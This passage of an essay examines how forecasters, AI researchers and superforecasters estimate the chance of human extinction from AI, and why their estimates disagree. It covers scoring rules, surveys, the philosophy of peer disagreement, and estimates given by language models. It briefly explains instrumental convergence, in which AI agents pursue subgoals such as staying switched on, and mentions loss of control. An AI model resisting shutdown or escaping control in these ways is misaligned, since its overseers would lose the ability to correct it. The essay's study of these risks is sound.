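Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules push estimates upwards. Under log scoring, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty, while one who gives 1% to something that doesn't happen loses almost nothing. They infer that a forecaster unsure between several figures should report one near the top of the range.

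This doesn't follow. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true probability is equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 10%. The average of these is 3.7%. The expected log penalties are:

| Figure reported | Expected penalty |
|---|---|
| 1% (the median) | 0.180 |
| 3.7% (the mean) | 0.158 |
| 10% (the top of the range) | 0.187 |

The mean scores best, as it must under a proper scoring rule, and the top of the range scores worst of the three. In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the rule favours the mean, but say the median may be closer to what we intuitively call someone's true belief. The mean is higher than the median when a range has a long upper tail. But reporting the mean isn't exaggeration, because it is the right probability to bet on, for the same reason as in the example of the thousand planets.

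Scoring would give forecasters an incentive to understate the risk of extinction itself. If humanity died out, nobody would be left to score the forecasts, so they could be scored only if humanity survived. The best score would then go to whoever said 0%, and a forecaster who cared only about the score would say 0% regardless of the evidence.

### Rewarding people for predicting each other

Researchers have therefore looked for a way to reward careful forecasts without waiting for the outcome. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose dividing people with strong records into separate groups and paying each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median.

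It isn't obvious why this should produce the truth. In their example, three people forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize if they all give the same answer. They could win by all saying zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. But suppose one of them always does the serious work, and the other two know it. They can then match that person only by doing the work too, as long as they expect careful people to reach the same answer.

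Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast outcomes such as the weather, share prices and Covid cases less than four weeks ahead. One group could win prizes for good Brier scores, and another, the reciprocal group, for matching the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. A control group's prizes did not depend on accuracy. On the main measure, the first two groups were equally accurate and both did better than the control group. On a second measure, which also counted how well people judged the range of possible outcomes, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the Brier group.

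Scoring forecasters on how well they predict another group's median answer can work when good evidence is available. To guess what superforecasters will say about tomorrow's temperature, a forecaster would check the weather forecast, which is also how they would predict the temperature itself. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that extra effort makes forecasts of extinction from AI more accurate. Careful forecasters might also reach very different answers. One who believes the risk is 20% but expects the other group's median to be 1% would then score best by answering 1%.

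The method can also discard secret evidence. Karger and colleagues consider a forecaster who finds a useful article in an obscure language. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding it too, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%, so the forecaster should use it. But suppose an Anthropic employee has seen confidential test results, and each person on the other team has a 0.1% chance of seeing them. There is then a 95% chance that none will, so the employee will usually score better by ignoring the results, even though they are some of the best evidence there is.

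Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, who support forecasting, acknowledge in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that the gains from it may be modest and limited to the next one to five years, though they think even that could save a huge number of lives.

Publishing the results may also weaken the method. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that now that the XPT's medians are public, a forecaster who wants to match other people can start from those figures and adjust them a little. Estimates could then converge from one tournament to the next without anyone learning anything new about AI.

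## How far apart informed estimates are

Forecasters' estimates have not converged. In surveys since 2022, median estimates of the chance of extinction or a comparable disaster by 2100 range from 0.38% to 25%, and individual answers vary far more.

| Group | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
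| 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | 25% |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment from AI, no date | 5% |
| 29 AI experts in the XPT, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| 88 superforecasters in the XPT, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |

Only the two XPT groups answered the same question.

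### The surveys of 2025 and 2026

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) surveys 339 experts whom policymakers might plausibly consult: computer scientists, economists, staff at AI companies and policy researchers. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same surveys. Panellists write down their reasons, and part of their pay depends on accuracy, though accuracy on a question about 2100 can't be rewarded this way.

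In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert thought a catastrophe by 2100 was five times as likely if AI progress is rapid as if it is slow. For a catastrophe by 2030, the difference was about twelvefold (1% if progress is rapid, 0.08% if it is slow). According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert attributes about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. In their written reasons, the experts disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective laws before AI could kill so many people.

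Superforecasters aren't always less worried than experts. Their median estimate of the chance of a disaster that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 was 70%, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public.

The 59 safety leaders answered before a summit on existential risk. The middle half of their estimates ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. People who think the risk is negligible rarely make a career of reducing it, which probably explains why nobody answered below 5%. The respondents also understood disempowerment differently. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was a significant possibility, while another didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it.

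For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing other people's reasons. On average, the experts gave a 21.5% chance that AI with dangerous capabilities would cause catastrophic harm within five years if organisations and governments carry on as usual. The average was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks.

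But catastrophic harm here has the low threshold described in the first section: a million deaths (about 0.01% of humanity), $100 billion in losses (less than Hurricane Katrina caused), or intangible harm such as the collapse of democracy. The top category on the severity scale that MIT FutureTech published runs from a million deaths to an existential threat to humanity. The 21.5% therefore can't be separated into a chance of extinction and a chance of something like a very expensive cyberattack. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equally severe, since a permanent authoritarian takeover might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

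LEAP's question about the smaller disaster is a closer comparison. Experts gave that disaster a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happens, a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031, which together imply very roughly a 16% chance by 2031. The Delphi panel gave 21.5% to a single kind of risk, with a threshold for deaths 20,000 times higher, so it seems more worried. Part of the difference may come from the intangible harms the Delphi panel counted, and part from its use of means, which a few high answers can raise.

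### The persuasion tournament

The XPT is still the best evidence on how far superforecasters and experts disagree about extinction, because both groups answered the same questions and had months to argue about them. From June to October 2022, 169 people made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them. They could win prizes for explaining their forecasts persuasively in writing, and the institute used reciprocal scoring for questions about dates after 2030. The tournament defined extinction as a world population below 5,000.

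Sources disagree about the size of the two groups. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but 88 superforecasters answered the questions about AI risk, so the two numbers are probably swapped. Most of the experts specialised in other dangers, such as nuclear war. Only 29 AI experts estimated the risk of extinction from AI, so their median of 3% is the fifteenth-highest answer.

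Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side persuaded the other much in four months of discussion. The researchers suspect that people looked for evidence to confirm their views because nobody could check a forecast for 2100 any time soon. The participants most worried about AI made extreme long-term forecasts but not extreme short-term ones, and they overestimated how worried other people were.

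The tournament's format may also be to blame for the lack of agreement. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, participants complained of hasty notes, teammates they knew as little more than usernames, and feedback that arrived after they had forgotten the question. One had wanted to set up calls to explore the disagreements. Better conversations might have brought the two sides together, even though months of written comments didn't.

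Some of the gap between the groups was about timing. Hadshar reports that in a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.225% and the AI experts' was 2%, about nine times as high. When the groups were asked to assume that AGI arrives by 2070, their medians were 1% and 6%. For extinction by 2200 on the same assumption, their medians were 3% and 7%, a little over a twofold difference.

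### What the medians hide

The institute has published the individual XPT answers, which differ enormously within each group. The highest superforecaster estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. Excluding the seven participants who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of estimates from superforecasters and experts ran from about one in a million to 37%, a ratio of roughly 390,000. The two groups' medians differed by a factor of only eight.

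The AI experts' estimates were closer together than the superforecasters', but even without two very low outliers, they ranged from about 0.1% to near certainty. Knowing only that a forecaster is an AI expert is therefore little help in guessing their estimate. The five AI experts who best predicted other participants' forecasts had a median estimate of 0.24%, below the superforecasters' 0.38%, though five people are too few to support much of a conclusion.

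LEAP's forecasts of AI progress and adoption show a similar pattern. Murphy and colleagues found only small, rarely statistically significant differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers. Individuals disagreed much more than these groups did. On questions where panellists gave a range as well as a best guess, disagreement between panellists accounted for 51% of the total variation and each panellist's own uncertainty for the other 49%. Knowing which expert to trust would therefore remove only about half of the variation. Nobody has published the same breakdown for extinction forecasts, and the split there could be different.

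In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate was 5% but the mean was 16.2%. Since half of the respondents answered 5% or less, the other half must have averaged between 27% and 32%, so the headline figure of 5% describes their views poorly.

Confidence intervals can also make experts seem to agree more than they do. The Delphi panel's average of 21.5% has a 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. That interval measures uncertainty about the average, and it would narrow if more experts took part, even if they disagreed just as much. A reader of the XPT results noticed that the top of the interval for superforecasters' estimates of extinction from all causes was only twice the bottom. Another commenter replied that the interval was for the median forecaster and didn't reflect each forecaster's own uncertainty.

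### Percentage points and ratios

Whether the XPT groups disagreed more about the near future or the distant future depends on how the gap is measured.

| Risk from AI | AI experts | Superforecasters | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% | 0.02 | 200 |
| Extinction by 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% | 1.1 | 37 |
| Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | 2.6 | 8 |
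| Catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% | 9.9 | 6 |

In percentage points, the groups nearly agree about 2030 and disagree most about catastrophe by 2100. In ratios the order is reversed.

Ratios are better for judging how much evidence it would take to settle a disagreement, because Bayes' rule multiplies odds. Moving someone from one in a million to one in 10,000, a change of about a hundredth of a percentage point, takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 100. Moving someone from 1% to 50%, a change of 49 points, takes almost the same.

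Percentage points are better than ratios for estimating how many lives a policy might save. They also give less weight to differences between tiny numbers, which forecasters may not intend precisely. Someone who answers 0.0001% might have been just as happy with 0.001%, but the choice changes the ratio between forecasts tenfold, and an answer of zero makes it infinite. The factor of 100 billion among superforecasters therefore probably exaggerates how much they disagree. Imprecise answers are much less likely to explain the difference between 3% and 30%.

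### How the question changes the answer

In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues randomly gave respondents one of three versions of the question about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment:

| Cause in the question | Responses | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

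Loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from it can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall. Yet the median estimate was 10% for loss of control and 5% for AI advances overall. The difference between the means is about 2.7 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. People may give the specific scenario a higher probability because it is easier to imagine. The doubling overstates the effect, however, because most people answer in round numbers, and a modest shift can move the median from 5% to 10%. The mean was only a fifth higher.

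The question's format also affects the estimates. In another part of the survey, respondents assumed that AI would one day outperform people at every task, and divided 100% probability among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. They gave "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" an average of 9%, well below the 16.2% for the direct question, even though this outcome is at least as broad and they were assuming very capable AI.

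Members of the public are far more sensitive to how a question is formatted. The institute asked some of them for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, and their median answer was 5%. Others saw the odds of some very unlikely events and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was about 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower. Because the second group got both a different format and examples, the experiment can't show which mattered more. People may also anchor on the numbers they see, and percentages draw attention to the range from 1 to 99.

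A Forecasting Research Institute staff member thought the effect would be weaker in the tournament, because most experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Grace and colleagues make a similar argument about AI researchers. But a critic replied on the institute's announcement that a much weaker effect could still be huge. If asking for odds instead of percentages lowered the AI experts' answers a thousandfold, their 3% would become about 1 in 33,000.

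Published figures can also anchor forecasts. XPT participants saw earlier expert estimates before giving their own, which may have made their answers more alike. In LEAP, forecasters predicted what share of American work hours AI would assist by 2030 after reading that the current share was 2%. A later version of the same research implied about 4.1%. The median expert forecast was 18%, and nobody knows whether the newer baseline would have changed it.

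Sometimes the problem is how researchers report an answer. Murphy and colleagues first wrote that the average expert gave a 23% chance that AI progress would be rapid by 2030. The survey had asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of events. A forecaster could answer 23% because they are sure that progress will be borderline and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid, or because they see a 23% chance that everyone will call it rapid. After readers pointed this out, the institute corrected the wording. The mistake matters for existential risk because readers could wrongly use the 23% as the weight for combining LEAP's estimates for rapid and slow progress into a single figure.

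None of this explains the gap between superforecasters and AI experts in the XPT, unless the two groups reacted to the same wording very differently.

### Who chooses to answer

Only 15% of the AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part in the 2023 survey. Of the 4,013 potential experts on LEAP's lists, 280 had completed at least one survey by the time of the first report. Murphy and colleagues gave more weight to underrepresented kinds of expert, and their main conclusions didn't change. Weighting can correct for characteristics such as field and seniority, but if people worried about AI are keener to answer, it can't remove that bias unless the researchers know who is worried.

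The XPT's experts were an unusual group. About 42% had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about existential risk is common, compared with 9% of superforecasters. The experts also dropped out at a higher rate, 51% to the superforecasters' 19%. One reader speculated that the experts who stayed were especially open to unorthodox ideas. A different set of 29 AI experts could easily have produced a median well above or below 3%.

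Selection can also hide disagreement. An economist who thinks extinction from AI is science fiction is unlikely to spend four months debating it, and some critics refuse to give a probability. The people who answer probably agree with each other more than informed people in general do, at least about whether the question is worth asking.

### Nuclear war and natural disasters

Forecasters also disagree about existential risks other than AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters and experts in the XPT were furthest apart in percentage points on AI and closest on nuclear war. For extinction from nuclear war by 2100, superforecasters gave 0.074% and experts gave 0.55%. The difference is less than half a percentage point, but the experts' estimate is 7.4 times the superforecasters', nearly as large as the ratio of eight for AI.

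Individual superforecasters' estimates also varied by several orders of magnitude for nuclear war and for natural dangers such as asteroids and volcanoes. The estimates for AI varied more, but not vastly more. Scientists have good records of asteroid impacts, yet forecasters still disagreed about the danger, so some of the disagreement probably comes from the difficulty of putting a number on any very unlikely event.

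Hadshar compares the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* (2020) with the superforecasters' medians for extinction by 2100. Ord's estimates are for existential catastrophe over about a century, a slightly broader outcome than extinction.

| Danger | Ord | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural disasters | 0.01% | 0.0043% | 2 |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% | 1.4 |
| AI | 10% | 0.38% | 26 |
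| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 0.01% | 330 |

Ord is only one person, but the pattern makes sense. The estimates are close for dangers that have a long record or involve weapons people have studied for decades, and far apart for technologies still developing.

People in the XPT who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give higher estimates for nuclear war and biological threats. Knowing more about AI would not explain a higher estimate for nuclear war, so this correlation suggests that some of the disagreement about AI comes from people's general views about how fragile humanity is.

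## Which disagreements are reasonable

The range of reasonable opinion may be narrower than the range of answers in a survey, because some answers can't be defended, or wider, if people with a defensible view never took part.

Some answers are easy to rule out, such as a higher probability of extinction by 2050 than by 2100. An answer of exactly zero is also hard to defend, because zero times any likelihood ratio is still zero, so no evidence could raise it. The seven people who gave that answer in the XPT may have meant only "negligible". Tests of consistency rule out little else, and forecasters who give 0.1% and 20% both pass them.

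Narrowing the range further means deciding whose answers come from ignorance or bias, which is much more contentious. It also isn't obvious how much well-informed, unbiased forecasters would still disagree.

### One rational answer or several

Uniqueness is the thesis that any body of evidence makes only one degree of belief rational. Permissivism is the view that the same evidence can allow several. Suppose the 0.1% forecaster and the 20% forecaster have read the same papers and discussed them for weeks. At least one of them has misjudged the evidence if uniqueness is true, but if permissivism is true, they may both have reasoned faultlessly, even though the second forecaster's odds are about 250 times the first's.

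Titelbaum and Kopec, in *When Rational Reasoners Reason Differently*, defend permissivism, the view that people with the same evidence can rationally reach different conclusions. They argue that, outside strict logical proof, evidence usually supports a conclusion only relative to a method of reasoning. Bayesians can represent a method as the prior a person would hold before seeing any evidence. "Objective" Bayesians think only one such prior is rational, while "subjective" Bayesians think several are. The 0.1% forecaster may begin with a strong presumption that the world will carry on much as before, and the 20% forecaster with a weaker one. If both presumptions are rational, both estimates can be rational too.

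*Epistemology of Disagreement* (Christensen, 2007) uses a medical example to argue that this tolerance is hard to maintain when something important depends on the answer. Two doctors examine the same patient, and only two theories could explain the symptoms. One theory is simpler, and the other fits the data slightly better. The first doctor cares more about simplicity and gives the simpler theory a 65% probability, while the second cares more about fit and gives it 35%. If the simpler theory is right, the patient needs an excruciatingly painful treatment. Christensen thinks it would be wrong for the first doctor to order that treatment while admitting that the colleague's figure has just as much support. A campaigner might want to halt AI development because they put the risk at 20%, while a company goes ahead because it puts the risk at 0.1%. Either would be in a similar position after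 conceding that the other's estimate is equally reasonable.

Greco and Hedden (2016), in *Uniqueness and Metaepistemology*, defend uniqueness, the view that a body of evidence supports at most one rational opinion on a question. They argue that we call opinions rational to help people decide whom to defer to. If two forecasters who disagree are both rational, calling them rational doesn't help a politician choose between them.

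Permissivists also have to explain why people should trust a way of reasoning that they got from their upbringing or their friends. Titelbaum and Kopec reply that chance also affects which evidence people come across, and nobody thinks that makes evidence worthless. If most permissible methods usually lead to the truth, picking one up by accident does no harm. It is plausible that most are this reliable for everyday questions, since evolution and culture have had a long time to weed out methods that fail. But nothing similar has tested anyone's way of reasoning about superintelligence. Permissivism might therefore imply that both forecasters are rational without giving anybody a reason to rely on either.

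Tokhadze (2023) takes an intermediate position in *The Uniqueness thesis*, holding that the same evidence can't justify believing both a claim and its opposite but may allow more than one degree of belief. Both forecasters here think extinction is unlikely, so both could be reasonable on this view, though a third who says 99% probably couldn't be. Christensen notes that when evidence is meagre, the one rational response may instead be a range of probabilities. If that range ran from 0.1% to 20% for AI, both forecasters would be wrong to commit to a single figure within it.

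If uniqueness is true, only one estimate is rational given the evidence, so the range of reasonable opinion has zero width in principle, for superintelligence as much as for coin tosses. The range could then be useful only as a measure of something more practical, such as how far apart people remain after an honest effort to find the right answer. By that measure, the range for AI is wide whether or not uniqueness is true.

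### Whether the two forecasters should move closer

Disagreement can be evidence that someone has made a mistake. In Christensen's best-known example, two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 per person and the other gets $45. They have been equally good at this in the past, and neither is especially tired or drunk. Christensen thinks each should now be about as confident in the other's answer as in their own. Likewise, a weather forecaster who gives a 55% chance of rain should lower that estimate after learning that an equally successful colleague, using the same data, gives 45%. Philosophers call this conciliation. Elga (2006) states a strong version in *Reflection and Disagreement*, that people should give an equal's conclusions the same weight as their own.

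The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) sets out a rule that usually goes with this view: reasons for discounting someone's opinion must be independent of the disagreement. One friend may discount the other's arithmetic because of the wine, but not because they got different answers.

The opposing view is that people may keep their own estimates despite disagreement. Some of its defenders appeal to private evidence, such as an insight that a person can't fully put into words, but the other side may have private evidence too. Critics of conciliation also object that it ignores who reasoned well. If the evidence supports 0.1%, the forecaster who saw this has to compromise with the one who didn't. The dispute continues. *More Hope for Conciliationism* (Justin, 2025) defends conciliation after a critic had written its "obituary".

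Even if both forecasters accept conciliation, they still have to agree on where the middle is:

| Way of splitting the difference | Combined estimate | Change in the 0.1% forecaster's odds | Change in the 20% forecaster's odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | 10% | 112 times higher | 2.2 times lower |
| Take the geometric mean of the odds | 1.6% | 16 times higher | 16 times lower |

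Averaging the probabilities requires a far larger change from the sceptic than from the more worried forecaster, even though it seems even-handed. This is true if we measure each change by the evidence that would normally justify it.

The friends and weather forecasters in Christensen's examples know they are equals because they have long track records. Nobody has a track record of forecasting human extinction, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this probably makes little difference, because people who can't tell which of them is better placed to judge should respond to disagreement much as equals would.

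Someone who is very sure that the climate is warming can regard a friend as equally well informed and still think the friend would be wrong if they denied it. A mass of data and a scientific consensus justify that certainty. A sceptic who is just as sure that AI won't wipe out humanity could also resist the 20% forecaster's view by reasoning the same way, but has neither a mass of data nor a scientific consensus to justify being so sure.

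People often change their forecasts less than equal weight would require. Alexander put the chance of extinction from AI at 33% before the XPT's much lower medians came out, and lowered it only to 20–25% in *The Extinction Tournament* (2023). This was partly because the sceptics' arguments seemed poor in a participant's account of the discussions. If Alexander judged them poor because they led to a low number, that would break the rule about independence. But it would be fair to discount people who had never seriously considered the case for worrying about AI.

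### Who counts as an expert

Conciliation doesn't help an outsider who doesn't know whose opinions deserve weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists five things that the philosopher Alvin Goldman thinks an outsider can check: the rival experts' arguments, whether other experts agree with them, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records. In medicine or engineering, track records can settle most doubts, because outsiders can see whether patients recover and bridges stand. No experts have a track record on extinction by AI. Machine learning researchers know how the systems work, safety researchers have thought hardest about how people might lose control of them, and superforecasters are good with probabilities. It isn't obvious which of these skills matters most.

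Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, investigated whether AI specialists even know the main ideas of AI safety. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and 111 responded. About two-thirds were academics and a sixth worked in industry. Only 9% were safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship that funded the survey. (The published averages for safety researchers are all multiples of one-seventh, so they probably come from just seven people.)

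One of the ideas was instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Many arguments that AI could be dangerous depend heavily on it. Yet 63% of respondents had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. (The abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, which doesn't match the results.) Respondents had gaps outside AI safety too, since 43% had never heard of empirical risk minimization, a standard idea in machine learning theory, or had only heard the name.

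People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. A handful of safety researchers who know the terms and worry about the risk could produce much of a correlation this weak. The contrast was sharper for scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people. Among those who knew that idea, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest.

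Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the safety literature than from disagreement with it. If so, we should give sceptics' estimates less weight. But scepticism could also cause the unfamiliarity, because people who find the idea far-fetched have less reason to read about AI safety than people who are already worried. Believers in astrology likewise know more of its vocabulary than other people do. A sceptic could also argue that the most concerned respondents may worry because they don't understand the systems well enough, since they knew slightly less about machine learning.

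Field also asked participants to read a short passage, either a warning about AI or other technology or a news article that mentioned no existential risk. The warnings had no clear effect on their opinions. This is weak evidence against the idea that sceptics just haven't heard the arguments, since participants read for only a few minutes.

A longer presentation did change some people's minds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event where Soares argued for the thesis of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote, and took questions. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the median estimate of existential risk if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. Of the 15 who had known a little about the subject, nine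 raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

The arguments can persuade newcomers, at least briefly. But before the talk, people who knew the subject well were not noticeably more worried than newcomers. This is some evidence against the view that familiarity produces concern, though newcomers who choose to attend such a talk are probably more worried than most newcomers.

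### Reasons to prefer superforecasters

*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) examines whether faster science is worth the added danger of engineered pandemics. Clancy had to choose between the XPT's superforecasters and its experts, whose forecasts implied an annual risk of extinction about 140 times as high. Clancy gave a three-in-four chance that the superforecasters were right.

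Part of the case was that XPT participants who predicted other people's forecasts well tended to be less worried. Among experts, the fifth who predicted best put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 1.1%, while the fifth who predicted worst put it at 32%. Clancy takes good predictions as a sign that someone understands the other side's arguments, but they may only show that the person's own views are common. Most participants gave low estimates, so if people assume that others think as they do, those with low estimates will predict best even if they don't understand the other side's arguments.

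Clancy also suspects that many experts are pessimists by temperament. The third of participants most worried about AI gave a 0.14% chance that a natural disaster such as an asteroid or a supervolcano would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100, while the least worried third gave 0.01%. People's views about AI should not affect their estimates of natural disasters, so probably either the first group is too pessimistic or the second is too optimistic. Clancy thinks excessive pessimism is more likely, because pessimists have a reason to become experts on catastrophe, and optimists have no special reason to enter forecasting tournaments, which they would lose if they were too optimistic.

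This is a good argument, but ordinary tournaments correct optimism about elections and prices, not about events that happen once in tens of thousands of years. The first group's figure implies such a natural disaster about once in 55,000 years, and the second group's about once in 780,000. Geologists and astronomers might be able to say which rate is closer to the truth, and that would test the groups' temperaments more fairly than any question about AI.

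Finally, Clancy cites what little is known about experts' track records. A group of specialists once estimated the chances of biological attacks by various organisations between 2013 and 2022. Their middle estimates add up to 2.75 attacks and their lowest to 1.23, and there was apparently one. That fits the low estimates only slightly better, because if attacks are independent, an average of 2.75 would still produce one or none about a quarter of the time.

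Clancy was writing about biology. Superforecasters have a worse record on AI, where they underestimated progress by more than the experts did. *The Extinction Tournament* quotes at length from an account of the tournament by Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who is worried about AI. McCluskey found that many superforecasters dismissed recent progress as hype, and that the discussion was spread too thinly over 59 questions to settle the important ones. But McCluskey also "didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning" among the participants, which is as much a reason to doubt the experts as the superforecasters. Outdated views of AI can't fully explain the disagreement. In May 2023, after the release of GPT-4 had changed the public debate, the institute went back to a few participants, and most kept their estimates.

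### How people end up in each group

Some invented numbers show how much selection could matter. Suppose 1,000 people study the case for existential risk from AI, and 900 of them put the risk at 1% while 100 put it at 20%. Fifty of those who said 20% take jobs in AI safety, along with nine of those who said 1%. A survey of the field would then find a median of 20%, although the median among all 1,000 is 1%.

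Something like this probably happened with the 59 safety leaders, none of whom gave an estimate below 5%, and with the XPT's experts, many of whom had attended an effective altruism meetup.

Selection can also lower estimates. Kestin and Soares point out that career choices could bias AI researchers towards low figures, presumably because people who expect AI to kill everyone are less likely to build it. People who profit from AI also have a motive to ignore the arguments. There is little direct evidence for this. In Field's survey, industry staff agreed only slightly more than academics that catastrophic risks are overstated, and they were the least likely to say that safety work wastes time. Some of the most alarming forecasts, including Hubinger's, also come from inside AI companies.

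Even strong evidence of bias wouldn't show which estimate is right. In the invented example, the 100 worried people might be the most gullible of the 1,000 or the most careful readers. If safety researchers would be worried whatever the facts were, their worry has a likelihood ratio of one, meaning it is evidence neither for nor against the risk. We should then go back to the estimate we would have had without it, which could be high or low.

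### Agreement among language models

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, found that language models agree about this risk far more closely than any human group does. In November 2026, Kauk put the question from the 2023 survey of AI researchers to 241 models from 33 developers, five times each. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers. If wide disagreement lowers confidence in a forecast, such close agreement might seem to raise it.

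If the models were 241 independent experts, their average of 10.2% would have a margin of error of only about 0.6 percentage points. But Kauk thinks their answers are unlikely to be independent. The models learned from much of the same text, which probably included published polls on this question, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. The way developers train models to behave may also make their answers more similar.

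Statisticians can work out how much such overlap matters. If the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of ρ, then averaging *n* forecasters is only as good as averaging

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, the 241 models are worth about ten independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.5, they are worth two, and adding another thousand models would make almost no difference.

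One of Kauk's results doesn't look like simple copying of published estimates. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Kauk suggests that advanced models may have some information about their own abilities, but stresses that the results don't show this. Newer models' estimates were also closer together than those of older models, which could mean that newer models share more training data. Kauk proposes checking whether the answers stay the same when developers leave published estimates out of the training data.

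People also copy each other, and compromising with those who disagree could make this worse. If everyone publishes only a compromise figure, later forecasters will count the same few opinions repeatedly. To avoid this, *The Extinction Tournament* suggests acting on the compromise but still telling other people one's original estimate.

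## Stating an estimate together with what is unknown

A forecaster who publishes a bare 5% gives readers no way to tell whether it rests on years of data or on a hunch. There are at least three other ways to express the same view:

| Form | What the forecaster might report |
|---|---|
| Single probability | 5% |
| Distribution over probabilities | 5% on average, and probably between 0.1% and 18% |
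| Set of probabilities | Anything from 0.1% to 20%, with no figure preferred |
| Belief and plausibility | The evidence supports extinction to a degree of 0.1% and leaves it 98% plausible |

Readers learn more from the longer forms about what the forecaster doesn't know. People disagree about whether these forms should change the number anyone acts on.

### Whether a range implies a single number

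In their article on the Abbottabad raid, Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a range always implies a single number. As in the example of the thousand planets, the right figure to bet on is the average. An analyst who finds 40% and 80% equally plausible as the chance that bin Laden is in the compound should therefore say 60%. Saying 50% would give the lower figure extra weight. If the analyst finds the higher figure twice as plausible as the lower one, the average is 67%.

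Forecasters can express second-order uncertainty as a distribution over probabilities, and the same reasoning reduces that distribution to its average. The curves Beta(1, 19) and Beta(50, 950) have very different widths, but both average 5%, so 5% is the right figure for a single bet. Friedman and Zeckhauser want analysts to report that figure and then say separately how much it might change. They want the second statement because they accept that "between 0 and 100 percent" and "50 percent" can mean different things to someone deciding whether to look for more information.

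It is less clear which number a range implies. Friedman and Zeckhauser use the midpoint when nothing favours one part of the range, which for 0.1% to 20% is about 10%. But another forecaster might take having no preference to mean that each order of magnitude is equally credible, so that the figure is as likely to be between 0.1% and 1% as between 1% and 10%. The average is then 3.8%. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), the philosopher Chandler makes a general argument of this kind. Someone who knows nothing about how long ice stays in a cloud also knows nothing about how fast it falls, but a probability spread evenly over one can't be spread evenly over the other.

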